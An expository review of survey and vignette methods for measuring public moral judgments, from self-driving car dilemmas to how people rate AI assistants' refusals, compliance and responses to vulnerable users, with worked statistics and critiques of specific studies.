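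The reply's stronger objection is that the first two options stated whom the car would kill, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. An equally accurate third option would have had the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this in a second study, of 843 Americans, where the third option said that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7 percent). But support for equality fell by at least 16 points on half the questions, and 53.1 percent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. The change of sample may explain some of the drop, since the first study had recruited people to resemble the two national populations and the second had not. Wording evidently affects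 the answers, but it is unlikely to explain such large majorities on gender and fitness.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that players could set after a session to show how much each feature should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 players, the midpoint was the most common setting for gender, fitness, social status, position and intervention, but not for species, number, age or law, where settings leaned clearly toward the side that players had favored in the crashes. The two methods clearly differed only on social status. Players had tended to save executives over homeless people, but they most often set the slider to equal treatment. Awad and colleagues suggest that players had an implicit bias that they would not want cars to act on.

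The sliders support Bigman and Gray on gender, fitness and status, but leave a real disagreement about age. They are not neutral evidence on age, because each slider started at an estimate of the player's preference based on the crashes just played, which would tend to keep answers near that estimate. Nearly everyone moved at least one slider, and the results looked similar among players who had moved the slider in question, but a player could move a slider and still stop short of the middle. Whether the German rule on age offends the public therefore depends on how the question is asked.

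Telling a car to treat people equally also doesn't specify what it should do, so respondents who chose that option could have had different rules in mind. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal features should not influence the decision, and that impartiality has to come with a rule for what to do. They gave respondents dilemmas about age, status and gender with three versions of the third, impartial option. The car either chose at random, alternated between staying on course and swerving, or always stayed on course. Impartiality was again the main preference, and staying on course was the most attractive rule, whereas earlier researchers had suggested random choice.

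### Too rare and too certain

Other critics reject the dilemmas altogether. In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, De Freitas and colleagues call arguments based on these dilemmas too contrived to be of practical use and say they should not inform engineering or policy. In *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, Anthony and De Freitas (2019) say cars are unlikely ever to face a forced choice between victims. Developers might instead teach a car to prioritize detecting and avoiding pedestrians over parked cars, much as people learn to drive. In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) propose testing whether a car has the common sense that people assume a human has after passing a driving test.

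Awad and colleagues argued that society has to agree beforehand on what cars should do in such crashes, however seldom they happen. Azim Shariff, a coauthor, argued more convincingly to Inside Science that driverless cars will constantly make decisions that shift risk from some people to others, even if they seldom face a choice of whom to kill. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also rejects what he calls the "Not Going to Happen Argument".

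The criticism that the scenarios assume certainty is harder to answer. Players knew exactly who stood in the road and who would die. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the project manageable. Certainty also makes the trade-off between the two sides clearer. If the elderly man might jump clear, a player could send the car toward him without valuing his life any less. When death is certain on either side, the odds can't explain the player's choice.

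But people may weigh a small risk of death differently from certain death. Krügel asked a representative sample in Germany about risky driving maneuvers and found people willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes earlier work by Shariff and two other Moral Machine researchers, in which people said a car should value passengers and pedestrians equally but preferred to buy one that put its passengers first. The conflict between passengers and everyone else may thus be milder when nobody is sure to die.

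An assistant's position differs from a car's on both counts. Requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose are presumably common, so rarity is a weak objection to studying them. But false certainty is a greater danger in vignettes about assistants. A vignette can state as fact that someone wants an address to return a wallet, while the assistant knows only that the user says so. Respondents who would help if the purpose were certain may hesitate when they have only the user's word, which is the situation a rubric has to cover.

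### What an additive model missed

With millions of verdicts, researchers could also look for interactions that nobody had predicted. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, took the 15.2 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians and started from a simple additive model, in which the value of saving a side is

v = Σᵢ uᵢnᵢ + Σₘ λₘfₘ

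Here nᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side, and uᵢ is the value of each. The second sum contains two penalties, one if saving the side requires the car to swerve and one if its members are crossing illegally; fₘ is 1 when a penalty applies and 0 otherwise, and λₘ is its size. The probability of saving the left side is then e^v(left) / (e^v(left) + e^v(right)). In this model, a girl adds the same value to her side regardless of who else is on either side.

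Agrawal and colleagues compared the additive model with a neural network, a flexible model that could learn any combination of the same facts. The additive model predicted better on small subsets of the data, but the network overtook it as the data grew. The researchers then looked for dilemmas where the two models disagreed most, worked out what the additive model lacked, added a rule and repeated the process.

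They used the network as a guide instead of the raw data because noise in the raw data can mislead. The additive model's largest error was on a dilemma in which 99.4 percent of 649 players had killed four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 percent did so. The 99.4 percent result was almost certainly noise, and trying to explain it would have misled a researcher.

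The network exposed a real failure of the additive model in dilemmas where the car could stay in its lane and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. In one such case, the model predicted that about 70 percent of players would stay, but only 30 percent did. The model had added the penalty for jaywalking to the penalty for swerving, and their sum outweighed the difference between a human and an animal. Players seem instead to have followed a rule that people come before animals, regardless of the other factors.

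Criminals were an exception. In a follow-up experiment, people choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals at rates 11 to 28 percent lower than other humans. A government might well refuse to follow this preference. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher, told Scientific American that the ranking of dogs above criminals was an example of the public suggesting something unethical.

In another interaction, players penalized a group less for crossing illegally when it contained only children than when an adult was with them. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people hold children less responsible for breaking the law. Their follow-up experiment mostly confirmed this, with three of the four predicted differences statistically significant. They also found and confirmed that when there was no crossing signal, players gave women and athletes in the car's path the benefit of the doubt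 but treated men and large people much as if they were jaywalking.

All these additions raised the model's accuracy only from 75.6 to 76.8 percent, which matched the network. Interactions matter more than that small gain suggests, because the additive model had predicted the wrong majority in a whole class of dilemmas. Those errors barely affected the total because most dilemmas were not of that kind. A rubric that adds points for each feature could have the same fault. If people hold a 15-year-old less responsible for wanting a confrontation than an adult, hostile intent should count for less in case 6 than in case 5, and a simple sum cannot represent that. Few studies of assistants will have enough verdicts to train a neural network, but with three or four features a researcher can list the plausible interactions in advance and recruit enough people to test them.

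### Designing a vignette for an assistant

A car in these dilemmas can only stay or swerve. An assistant has more choices, so a vignette that allows only "help" and "decline" would repeat the mistake Bigman and Gray identified. In the hypothetical address example, 90 percent of respondents want the assistant to help in case 1, but only 50 percent do in case 3, where the possible harm is physical danger. Given more options, the same people might answer as follows.

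| Verdict (percent of respondents) | Case 1 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how to search public records | 55 | 10 |
| Explain, and warn about misuse | 15 | 15 |
| Ask the user for more information first | 5 | 20 |
| Suggest handing the wallet to the bus company | 20 | 40 |
| Decline | 5 | 15 |

In the forced choice, half the public appears to want a refusal in case 3, and severity appears to raise refusals by 40 points. When the other options are available, only 15 percent want a refusal, and severity raises that figure by 10 points. Severity still cuts support for unqualified help from 55 percent to 10, but it mostly moves people toward a safer kind of help. A developer who had seen only the forced-choice results might write a rubric that rewards too many refusals.

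The extra options need fair wording, or they will attract people the way "treat equally" did. For example, "Ask the user for more information first" delays honest users, and dishonest users can lie, but the option sounds as if it has no drawbacks. The vignette should state such drawbacks for every option or for none. Each option should also describe something the assistant could do. "Respond responsibly" would be popular, but a developer couldn't use that result to decide what the assistant should do, just as "treat equally" didn't settle what the car should do.

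Researchers can avoid forcing respondents to choose based on irrelevant features by asking about one request at a time. If they describe a 15-year-old and a 35-year-old making the same request and ask whom the assistant should help, a respondent who thinks age is irrelevant still has to pick one. The choice is also artificial, because an assistant can help both. When people judge each request separately, that respondent can give the same verdict twice, and if most people do so, the estimated effect of age will be close to zero.

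Researchers should decide whose verdicts they want before recruiting participants. A random sample of 1,000 adults estimates a percentage with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The Moral Machine's standard error is smaller, but if volunteers' views differ from the public's by 5 points, recruiting millions of them won't remove that error.

The average from a representative sample can hide the views of the people a decision affects most. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (2025), Dong and two Moral Machine researchers, Bonnefon and Rahwan, asked Americans whether an AI program should decide welfare claims if it were faster than public servants but wrongly rejected more people. On a 100-point scale, claimants were on average 5.9 points less willing than other people to accept the AI. Because claimants made up only about a fifth of the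 sample, the overall average was about 1 point from the non-claimants' average and nearly 5 points from the claimants'.

The majority misjudged the minority's view even when asked to imagine it. Non-claimants who tried to answer as claimants overestimated claimants' acceptance of AI by 6.4 points, and by 4.2 points in a British study that paid people for accurate guesses. For the address vignette, the minority might be teenage users or people whom a stranger has tracked down. A researcher who wants their verdicts will have to recruit enough of them to report their answers separately.

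## The case for changing one feature at a time

In the hypothetical address example, more severe harm lowered support for helping by an average of 30 percentage points, but no single request showed a 30-point drop. Researchers who change one feature at a time prefer to report the effect in a specific vignette that people can read. They write a *minimal pair*, two vignettes that differ in only one feature, and compare the verdicts.

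Comparing two vignettes that differ in one detail requires only simple statistics. If people would help in one version and refuse in the other, that detail made the difference, because nothing else changed. The researcher doesn't have to decide how common each combination of features should be, and respondents don't have to keep ten facts in mind. A developer or a skeptical member of the public can read both versions and judge whether the comparison is fair.

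A pair also makes a rubric easier to fix. Suppose respondents would help a 35-year-old find the address but not a 15-year-old, while a grader using the rubric gives the same helpful answer 9 out of 10 in both cases. The rubric's writers can then check whether it mentions age. If it doesn't, they know what to add, and if it does, the grader has misread or ignored that line. An average effect of age over hundreds of combinations might reveal the same mismatch, but it wouldn't give the writers a specific conversation to work on.

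### Harm, help and intention

The best-known minimal pair in moral psychology is about a company chairman. For *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) recruited 78 people in a Manhattan park. Some read a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and it harms the environment. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

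Of the people who read about harm, 82 percent thought the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 percent of those who read about help thought he had helped it intentionally. In both stories he foresaw the side effect and was indifferent to it. Philosophers had argued over whether a foreseen side effect can ever be intentional. Alfred Mele had said it never can, but he retracted this view after an early version of Knobe's paper.

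The result might have depended on something specific to corporations or pollution, so Knobe wrote a second pair of vignettes. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill orders a squad to the top of it, which moves the soldiers either into the enemy's line of fire or out of it. Among 42 new participants, 77 percent thought he had intentionally put the soldiers in danger, and 30 percent thought he had intentionally taken them out of it. Across both experiments, participants gave an average of 4.8 points of blame for harm and 1.4 points of praise for help, on scales from 0 to 6. Knobe suggested that this difference between blame and praise might explain why people more often judged harm to be intentional.

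The pair of vignettes showed that the kind of side effect mattered, but not why. Knobe later replied to two critics, Adams and Steadman, who accepted that people talk about the two cases differently but questioned what this showed. Even a perfectly controlled edit does not settle this kind of dispute.

Pairs can also separate features that usually occur together. People who mean harm tend to cause more of it than people who don't, so everyday cases seldom show whether observers are reacting to the intention or to the result. Young and Saxe (2011) give the example of a hunter who shoots his partner. People generally forgive him if he was aiming at a bird, but think he deserves punishment if he was aiming at the partner. Only the intention differs between the two cases. To isolate the result, a researcher could write a second pair in which the hunter aims at his partner and either hits him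 or misses.

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, compared the effects of what happened, whether the agent caused it, what the agent believed and what the agent wanted. Judgments of whether an action was wrong or permissible depended mainly on the agent's mental states, while judgments of blame and punishment also depended on whether the agent had caused harm. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe the finding about wrongness more strongly, saying that judgments depended on whether the agent wanted and expected harm, regardless of whether any occurred or how great it was.

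The same distinction could matter for verdicts on an assistant. Suppose an assistant explains how to find the address, and the user then either returns the wallet or attacks the stranger. People might judge the answer equally appropriate in both versions but blame the assistant more in the second. Because a grader has to score an answer before anyone knows what the user will do with it, a rubric should ask about appropriateness rather than blame, and the vignette should usually leave out what happened next. Kupfer et al. also note that people may infer a bad intention from a bad outcome. These findings don't show how much a user's intent affects verdicts, because Cushman's agents acted on their own intentions, while an assistant acts on someone else's request.

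### Writing a pair

The researcher starts with a base case and edits one feature. In the address vignette, the user wants to "return a wallet the stranger left on a bus". In a hostile version, the user might want to "continue a quarrel the stranger began on a bus", which keeps the length and setting the same. If the hostile user were instead "furious and determined to make the stranger pay", the tone would change along with the intent, and readers might be reacting to the anger.

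Small edits to a vignette tend to require others. When Knobe replaced "harm" with "help", the vice-president's "but" also had to become "and". The second change is probably harmless, but a researcher should look for such changes before printing the survey.

Independent readers then check that the feature changed. Each reader should see only one version and say what the user wants, without knowing what the researcher expects to find. Asking them about the other features also helps, because an edit can change what people assume about facts it doesn't mention.

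This check may eliminate most pairs. Zheng and colleagues, who ran the refusal experiment described earlier, built QueryShift, a set of neutral questions, such as how to check someone's academic achievements, each paired with a benign and a malicious motivation. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the material and then judged whether each motivation had come out as intended. The researchers then tested 280 queries with 672 paid readers. Six readers classified each motivation as benign, malicious or ambiguous, and the researchers kept only queries on which at least five of the six agreed with the model. That left 45 queries, about one in six.

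Readers can tell the motivations in those 45 queries apart, but many of the pairs differ in more than motivation. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the two versions as similar as possible. But in 19 of the 20 queries used in their experiment, the benign version gives the user a role, such as science teacher, notary public or genealogist, while the malicious version describes only what the user is planning. The benign user therefore often sounds better qualified as well as better intentioned. For the question about how companies prevent network intrusions, a better-matched pair would make both users IT specialists, one protecting an employer's network and the other breaking into a competitor's.

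Once one pair of vignettes works, the researcher makes the same edit in many base cases, because a result from a vignette about addresses may be specific to addresses. Suppose that a hostile intent lowers support for helping by an average of 25 points across 20 different requests, and that the effects have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the average is then 20/√20, or about 4.5 points, which gives the researcher grounds for a claim about similar requests in general. The researcher couldn't calculate that standard error from a single request, even with a million respondents, because one request doesn't show how much the effect varies between requests.

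### Counting the people who change their verdict

If the same people judge both versions, the researcher can see whose verdict changed. Suppose 200 people judge whether an assistant should tell a user how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key. In one version the cabinet belongs to the user, and in the other it belongs to the user's roommate.

| | Refuse for the roommate's cabinet | Comply for the roommate's cabinet | Total |
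|---|---|---|---|
| Comply for the user's own cabinet | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Refuse for the user's own cabinet | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Sixty people switched from "comply" to "refuse" and 10 switched the other way, so changing the owner lowered support for complying by (60 − 10)/200, or 25 percentage points.

To find out whether chance could explain this, the researcher can use McNemar's test, which is designed for paired yes-or-no answers. It ignores the 130 people who gave the same verdict twice. If ownership made no difference, the other 70 would be equally likely to move in either direction, and about 35 would go each way. The test statistic is

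(60 − 10)² / (60 + 10) = 2,500/70 ≈ 35.7

If ownership had no effect, this figure would exceed 3.84 by chance about one time in twenty, and 35.7 less than once in a hundred million. The standard error of the net effect is √(70 − 50²/200)/200, or about 0.038, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 18 to 32 points. If fewer than about 25 people change their verdicts, an exact version of the test is safer.

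Pairing lets a study reach the same precision with far fewer people. If separate groups had judged the two versions and produced the same totals, 75 percent and 50 percent in favor of complying, the researcher would have needed about 610 people to get the same standard error. The researcher also couldn't have identified the 10 people who were more willing to help with the roommate's cabinet. Those people may have clicked carelessly or imagined an emergency, and with pairing the researcher can ask them.

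The drawback of showing people both versions is that they can spot the edit. A respondent who would never have thought about ownership may notice that it changed and decide that it is supposed to matter. Researchers can put unrelated cases between the two versions and randomize which comes first. Randomizing the order also lets them compare first verdicts alone, though this loses the extra precision of comparing each person's two verdicts. Knobe avoided the problem by showing each person only one version.

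### Benign and malicious users

Zheng and colleagues used the 20 queries in an experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each participant played a user of four chatbots, one for each safety concern: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. The participant asked each chatbot one question with a benign motivation and a different one with a malicious motivation. Participants rated each reply on several seven-point scales, giving eight evaluations per person and 3,840 in all.

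The replies followed five strategies. In *full compliance*, the chatbot answered completely. In a *direct refusal*, it declined without elaborating, and in an *explanation-based refusal*, it gave a reason. In *redirection*, it declined but offered information on a safer, related topic. In *partial compliance*, it gave general information without usable specifics and did not say it was withholding anything.

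The reply's strategy explained 21.9 percent of the variance (eta squared) in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the user's motivation explained 0.04 percent. A direct refusal scored 2.36 points below full compliance, and partial compliance scored 0.62 below. A malicious motivation changed the average rating by 0.07 points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on writing thoughtful refusals rather than on detecting harmful intent.

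The figure for motivation is misleading, though, because the analysis includes a third factor, alignment. For half the participants, in what Zheng and colleagues call the aligned condition, the chatbots complied with benign requests and used one of the other four strategies on malicious ones. For the other half, in the misaligned condition, the chatbots complied with malicious requests and held back on benign ones. Motivation and strategy together therefore determine whether a reply is aligned. When the regression includes alignment as a separate factor, it attributes part of the effect of motivation to alignment.

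In a further regression, Zheng and colleagues also let the effect of motivation differ by strategy. This regression has 11 coefficients for only ten kinds of encounter (five strategies with two motivations each), so many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well and no single one can be interpreted alone. Added together, however, they still give the average rating for each kind of encounter. For ethical appropriateness, the averages are approximately these:

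| Reply | Benign user | Malicious user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 6.12 | 5.81 | −0.31 |
| Partial compliance | 5.46 | 5.25 | −0.21 |
| Explanation-based refusal | 4.20 | 4.84 | +0.64 |
| Redirection | 4.10 | 4.40 | +0.30 |
| Direct refusal | 3.07 | 4.15 | +1.08 |

On a seven-point scale, people rated a blunt refusal more than one point more appropriate when the user meant harm. About 240 people rated it under each motivation, so the standard error of this difference would be below 0.3 even if the ratings were as spread out as the scale allows. A malicious motivation made refusals look better and compliance look slightly worse, and these effects nearly cancel when averaged across responses. Zheng and colleagues infer from the same regression that malicious users react more negatively to refusals than benign users do. In the ratings of ethical appropriateness, this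 is true only of partial compliance, and the difference is slight.

Strategy still mattered more than motivation, and malicious users still rated full compliance highest. One likely reason is that the questions were mild, such as how vaccines work or what the benefits of a balanced diet are. The researchers also screened every reply for harmful content, so a complete answer gave a malicious user little to misuse. Participants also judged as the user, who wants an answer, and an onlooker might have been less forgiving. Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that people kept to their roles. Someone assigned to plan blackmail may have answered as a decent person with an ordinary question about family history, which would shrink the effect of motivation.

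The researchers also tested the pairs on automated graders: five reward models, which score replies during a model's training, and GPT-4o as a judge. On the QueryShift questions, most of the reward models favored full or partial compliance for a benign user and direct or explanation-based refusals for a malicious one. The participants' preferences didn't switch in this way, so these reward models gave motivation much more weight than the participants did. Either the graders are too strict about harmless answers or people playing the user are too lenient. The pairs can't show which is true, but they identify motivation as the detail for a developer to investigate.

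### Vulnerable users

A researcher can keep the question and the answer fixed and change only the person who receives it. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, gives the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. The assistant suggests a moderate calorie deficit, regular exercise and no fewer than 1,200 calories a day. This advice is sensible for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has recently finished treatment for anorexia.

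The researchers scored advice from three leading models on health and personal finance in this way. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, but a language model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. Without information about the user, o3 rated health advice about 5 on average (safe). With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it rated the same advice about 3 (somewhat unsafe). For users with low vulnerability, the averages were between 5.1 and 5.4. Financial advice showed a similar pattern.

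These scores measure how much weight one model, following one set of grading instructions, gives to vulnerability. They don't directly measure public opinion, and Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate o3's ratings against those of human experts. The profiles also differ in many ways. In the diet example, the teenager is younger than the runner, has few friends and lives with a depressed mother, so a lower score could reflect any of these facts. In a minimal pair, both users would be 17 and have the same family and friends, but only one would have had anorexia. A researcher could then show both versions to members of the public and to the grader, and compare the drop in the public's ratings with the drop in the grader's.

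### Replacing a person with an AI

Another kind of pair changes who acts. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, asked people about companies that had appointed either an AI or a human executive to enforce ethical rules, such as a ban on forced labor among suppliers. They took unusual care to match the two versions. Both agents had completed the same ethics training and did the same work, described in the same words. The researchers named the AI Evalu8 so that it would be a single identifiable agent like the executive, and described it as self-learning to match a human's autonomy.

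People were somewhat more willing to buy athletic shoes when the AI was in charge than when the executive was, averaging 4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale. Australian students gave similar answers about milk and T-shirts. In a third study, about a bank, the gap was about one point, 5.24 to 4.21, on a measure that combined willingness to use the bank with how appropriate the agent's actions seemed. Participants also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives, and Nyilasy and colleagues think this explains the preference.

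They tested the explanation in a fourth study by telling some participants that the agent had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. If suspicion of humans produced the gap, the gap should have closed when both agents had a bad record, but it only narrowed from 0.32 to 0.30. The researchers point out that people still suspected the human more, even with this information. The explanation may be right, but this test gives it little support.

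Financial motive could also explain the results. In several of these studies, participants learned that the company paid its executives according to profits, and the human in charge was an executive. Replacing the executive with Evalu8 therefore removed both the human and the financial motive to cheat. A salaried inspector with no bonus would have made a better comparison.

In the last study, Nyilasy and colleagues called the human "Everett" instead of "an executive" and varied the job. Participants used a slider from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI) to show which would produce more ethical outcomes. The average was 46.9 when the job was to enforce existing rules and 34.5 when it was to decide what the rules should be. People were more open to an AI in the enforcement job, but even there the average did not differ detectably from the midpoint. The study therefore found no preference for the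 AI when people compared the two directly, but it did find that the effect of replacing a person with an AI depends on the job.

### One setting of everything else

Pairs can also keep the request the same and vary only the reply. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, wrote ten scenarios in which someone gives a robot an unsafe command, such as to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot obeyed, refused while expressing concern that someone could get hurt, or refused and proposed a safer alternative. Each of 54 participants read all ten scenarios, with one of the three replies chosen at random for each. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in the robot at 2.84 when it obeyed, and at 6.11 and 6.20 for the two kinds of refusal.

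The participants were mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, and Kuzmenko and Shvai recommend re-estimating the results with more diverse groups. But a gap of more than three points is unlikely to be due to sampling chance within this group. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite. Their participants preferred full compliance to every kind of refusal.

Several differences between the two experiments could have contributed to their results. The most obvious is danger, since obeying the robot's supervisor could injure someone, while answering a question about vaccines could hardly hurt anyone. The participants also had different roles (observers in one study, users in the other), and they judged a robot in one and a chatbot in the other. Neither experiment tests whether danger mattered, because neither varied it while holding everything else the same.

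The main limit of the method is that a pair of vignettes measures a feature's effect at only one setting of the others. At other settings, the effect may be smaller or even reversed. Young and Saxe found that the effect of intent differs across moral domains, so a pair about physical harm may be a poor guide to a request that offends people for some other reason. In the address example, comparing cases 1 and 3 would show that severity lowers support by 40 points, while comparing cases 5 and 7 would show a drop of 20.

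Testing more pairs reduces the problem, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of features. If a vignette has four features with two levels each, testing one feature at every combination of the other three takes eight pairs, which together make up the 16 vignettes of a full factorial design. Researchers usually settle for a varied set of base cases and report the average effect and its spread. That average depends on which base cases they chose, much as an AMCE depends on the profile distribution. If most of the base cases involve mild requests, as in QueryShift, the average will mainly reflect the feature's effect on verdicts about mild requests.

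## The case for realistic cases and for asking people directly

Researchers have to decide beforehand which features to vary, whether they vary one or many. An experiment on intent, severity and age can't show that people care most about whether a request is illegal if no vignette mentions the law. Researchers can avoid this guesswork by collecting verdicts on many varied, realistic requests and working out afterwards which features went with which verdicts, or by asking people what matters to them.

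### Inferring weights from varied requests

*Learning What Evaluators Value*, a 2026 paper, gives a simple example of the first approach, using peer reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In 2024 and 2025, ICLR's reviewers scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and gave it an overall rating. Nobody varied these qualities on purpose, but a regression of the overall rating on the three scores shows how much the rating tends to rise with one score when the other two stay the same.

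Researchers can use the same method with requests to an AI assistant. They collect a wide range of requests, describe each one by dozens of features and look for the features that best predict people's verdicts. The main advantage is that they can discover important features nobody had thought to test. With realistic requests, people also have to guess the user's purpose from the wording, as an assistant does.

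*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 150 requests. They are realistic in style, but a language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them. It turned each of 5,692 existing test prompts into a series of 11, running from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. One example series that the researchers gave the model starts with how a lock works and ends with how to pick a house lock quickly, quietly and without leaving a trace. A search algorithm then selected 150 of the 62,612 resulting prompts, covering many topics and mostly from the middle of the range, where people were likely to disagree.

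Other models then scored each request on 16 kinds of harmful action (such as criminal activities), 7 harmful effects (such as physical harm) and 39 groups of values, rights and duties. Li and colleagues count 64 features, including the harm level DeepSeek had assigned, but the ones they list add up to 63.

One hundred people in the United States rated all 150 requests from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). They were told to imagine that the assistant had given a helpful and accurate response. Their ratings therefore measure how harmful it would be to help, which is not quite the same as whether the assistant should refuse. They seem to have paid attention, since a few clearly harmful requests added as a check averaged 92 and a few clearly harmless ones averaged 7.

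The regression had this form:

yᵢⱼ = a + uᵢ + Σₖ bₖxⱼₖ + eᵢⱼ

yᵢⱼ is person i's rating of request j, xⱼₖ is how strongly request j shows feature k, and bₖ is the feature's coefficient. The constant a is the baseline rating, uᵢ accounts for person i's tendency to rate everything high or low, and eᵢⱼ is the unexplained part of the rating. Li and colleagues used lasso, which penalizes large coefficients and so sets those of the least useful features to zero. This left 42 features.

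Child harm, self-harm and criminal activities were associated with higher ratings, while psychological and social harm had negative coefficients. Li and colleagues conclude that people tend to give more weight to immediate, tangible risks than to abstract, institutional or psychological ones.

The 42 features explained 27.3 percent of the variance in the ratings (a fixed-effects R² of 0.273). No description of the requests could have predicted every rating, because people rated the same request differently. Li and colleagues ran a similar regression on the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes each request. That regression explained 39.1 percent of the variance, so the readable features explained about 70 percent as much.

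The raters' own traits, such as education, politics and moral values, explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings. Everyone rated the same requests, which ranged from benign to harmful, so most of the variation was bound to come from the requests. The small share explained by traits therefore doesn't show that people agreed. Models predicted a person's ratings better from that person's earlier ratings than from the group's averages, so people differed in consistent ways that the measured traits mostly missed.

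### Why the coefficients are not causal effects

The negative coefficient for psychological harm doesn't mean that people think a request is less harmful if it could cause psychological harm. One reason is that DeepSeek's harm level was also a candidate predictor in the regression. Suppose people give harmless requests, at level 0, an average rating of 10. At level 0.6, they give requests that threaten physical harm an average of 75 and requests that threaten psychological harm an average of 55. A regression on harm level and psychological harm fits these averages exactly with a coefficient of −20 for psychological harm. That coefficient compares requests that DeepSeek put at the same level. Requests that threaten psychological harm are still rated 45 points above harmless ones, because the harm level term adds 65 points at level 0.6.

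A coefficient can also include the effect of something that the researcher didn't measure. Suppose that physical danger raises a harm rating by 20 points and a hostile purpose raises it by 30. If 80 percent of the dangerous requests are hostile, but only 20 percent of the safe ones are, a researcher who records only danger will find a difference of

20 + 30 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 38 points

This is nearly twice the true effect of danger. Randomizing purpose and danger separately would prevent this error.

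Measuring both features solves this problem, but the regression has to separate their effects using the requests in which one appears without the other. The more the features overlap, the fewer such requests there are. Li and colleagues limited the overlap by requiring every feature to have a *variance inflation factor* below 5. At a factor of 5, the standard error of a feature's coefficient is √5, or about 2.2, times as large as it would be if the feature were unrelated to the others.

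The small number of requests also limits the study. It has 15,000 ratings, but the features vary only between the 150 requests, which is fewer than four requests for each feature that lasso kept. If one request contains an alarming phrase that none of the features describe, all 100 people who rate it read the same phrase, so their ratings aren't 100 independent pieces of evidence about child harm or crime.

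Li and colleagues describe a regression that accounts for differences between people, but they mention no similar adjustment for differences between requests. If those differences cause a tenth of the unexplained variance, the standard errors should be about √(1 + 99 × 0.1), or 3.3, times as large. Li and colleagues report that 36 of the 42 coefficients were statistically significant, but some of those might not be after this correction.

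To find out whether people really count psychological harm for less, a researcher would have to vary the kind of harm separately from everything that usually comes with it. Suppose a user asks for help getting back at a coworker. The vignettes could vary

- whether the coworker would be in pain, humiliated or shunned by colleagues
- whether this would last a day or six months
- whether the coworker is an adult or a 16-year-old
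- whether the user wants revenge or wants the coworker to stop bullying someone else

These features have 24 combinations. Varying how long the harm lasts would keep physical harm from being a proxy for serious harm in general. The researcher would then repeat the design with several dozen other requests, because people may have particular views about quarrels at work.

DeepSeek's series of 11 requests can't replace this experiment because several features could change at each step. DeepSeek was told to increase harm by making a request more specific, alluding to forbidden activities or making more people see it as wrong. PluriHarms is more useful for choosing which features to test. For example, a researcher who had planned to vary only intent and severity might add the kind of harm after seeing its results.

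### Asking for the weights

The other alternative is to ask people what should count and how much. In the CoVal project, Hitzig and colleagues showed each participant up to 20 prompts. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible responses, then rated six criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10. They could also write and rate their own criteria.

The roughly 1,000 participants came from 19 countries. Language models filtered out unusable entries, such as a demand to "be neutral and take a position on one side", leaving 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

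Some of the criteria would have been hard to find any other way. In one prompt, a manager asked how to avoid hiring women as leaders, and a participant wanted the reply to mention successful women such as Indra Nooyi, the former chief executive of Pepsi. The criteria also show what people disagree about. A prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal led to one criterion against adding moral or religious commentary and another for explaining the Islamic context. Rankings alone would have shown a developer that people preferred different replies, but not that religion was one of the reasons.

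In the later test on new replies, the criteria predicted verdicts moderately well. The test covered 140 of the prompts and 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. When two replies had nearly equal scores, the scores were little better than chance at predicting which one a person would prefer, but they were more reliable when the gap between them was large.

In the original study, the scores matched the crowd's ranking on only 61 percent of pairs, or 58 percent with a shorter list of the most popular compatible criteria. This result is more surprising because the participants had just ranked those responses, so they were in a good position to say why they ranked them as they did. However, these figures compare one crowd average with another, so they don't show whether any individual's ratings matched that person's choices. The formula that combines the ratings could also have caused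 the mismatch.

Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that their participants opted in and that the prompts were synthetic and chosen for being contentious, so the results don't show what people in general want. Some people are better than others at putting their wishes into words. The six ready-made criteria may have anchored people's answers or missed what mattered in a particular prompt, and the models that cleaned up the data may have been biased. Only the person who wrote an additional criterion rated it, so the study doesn't show how many others would have agreed.

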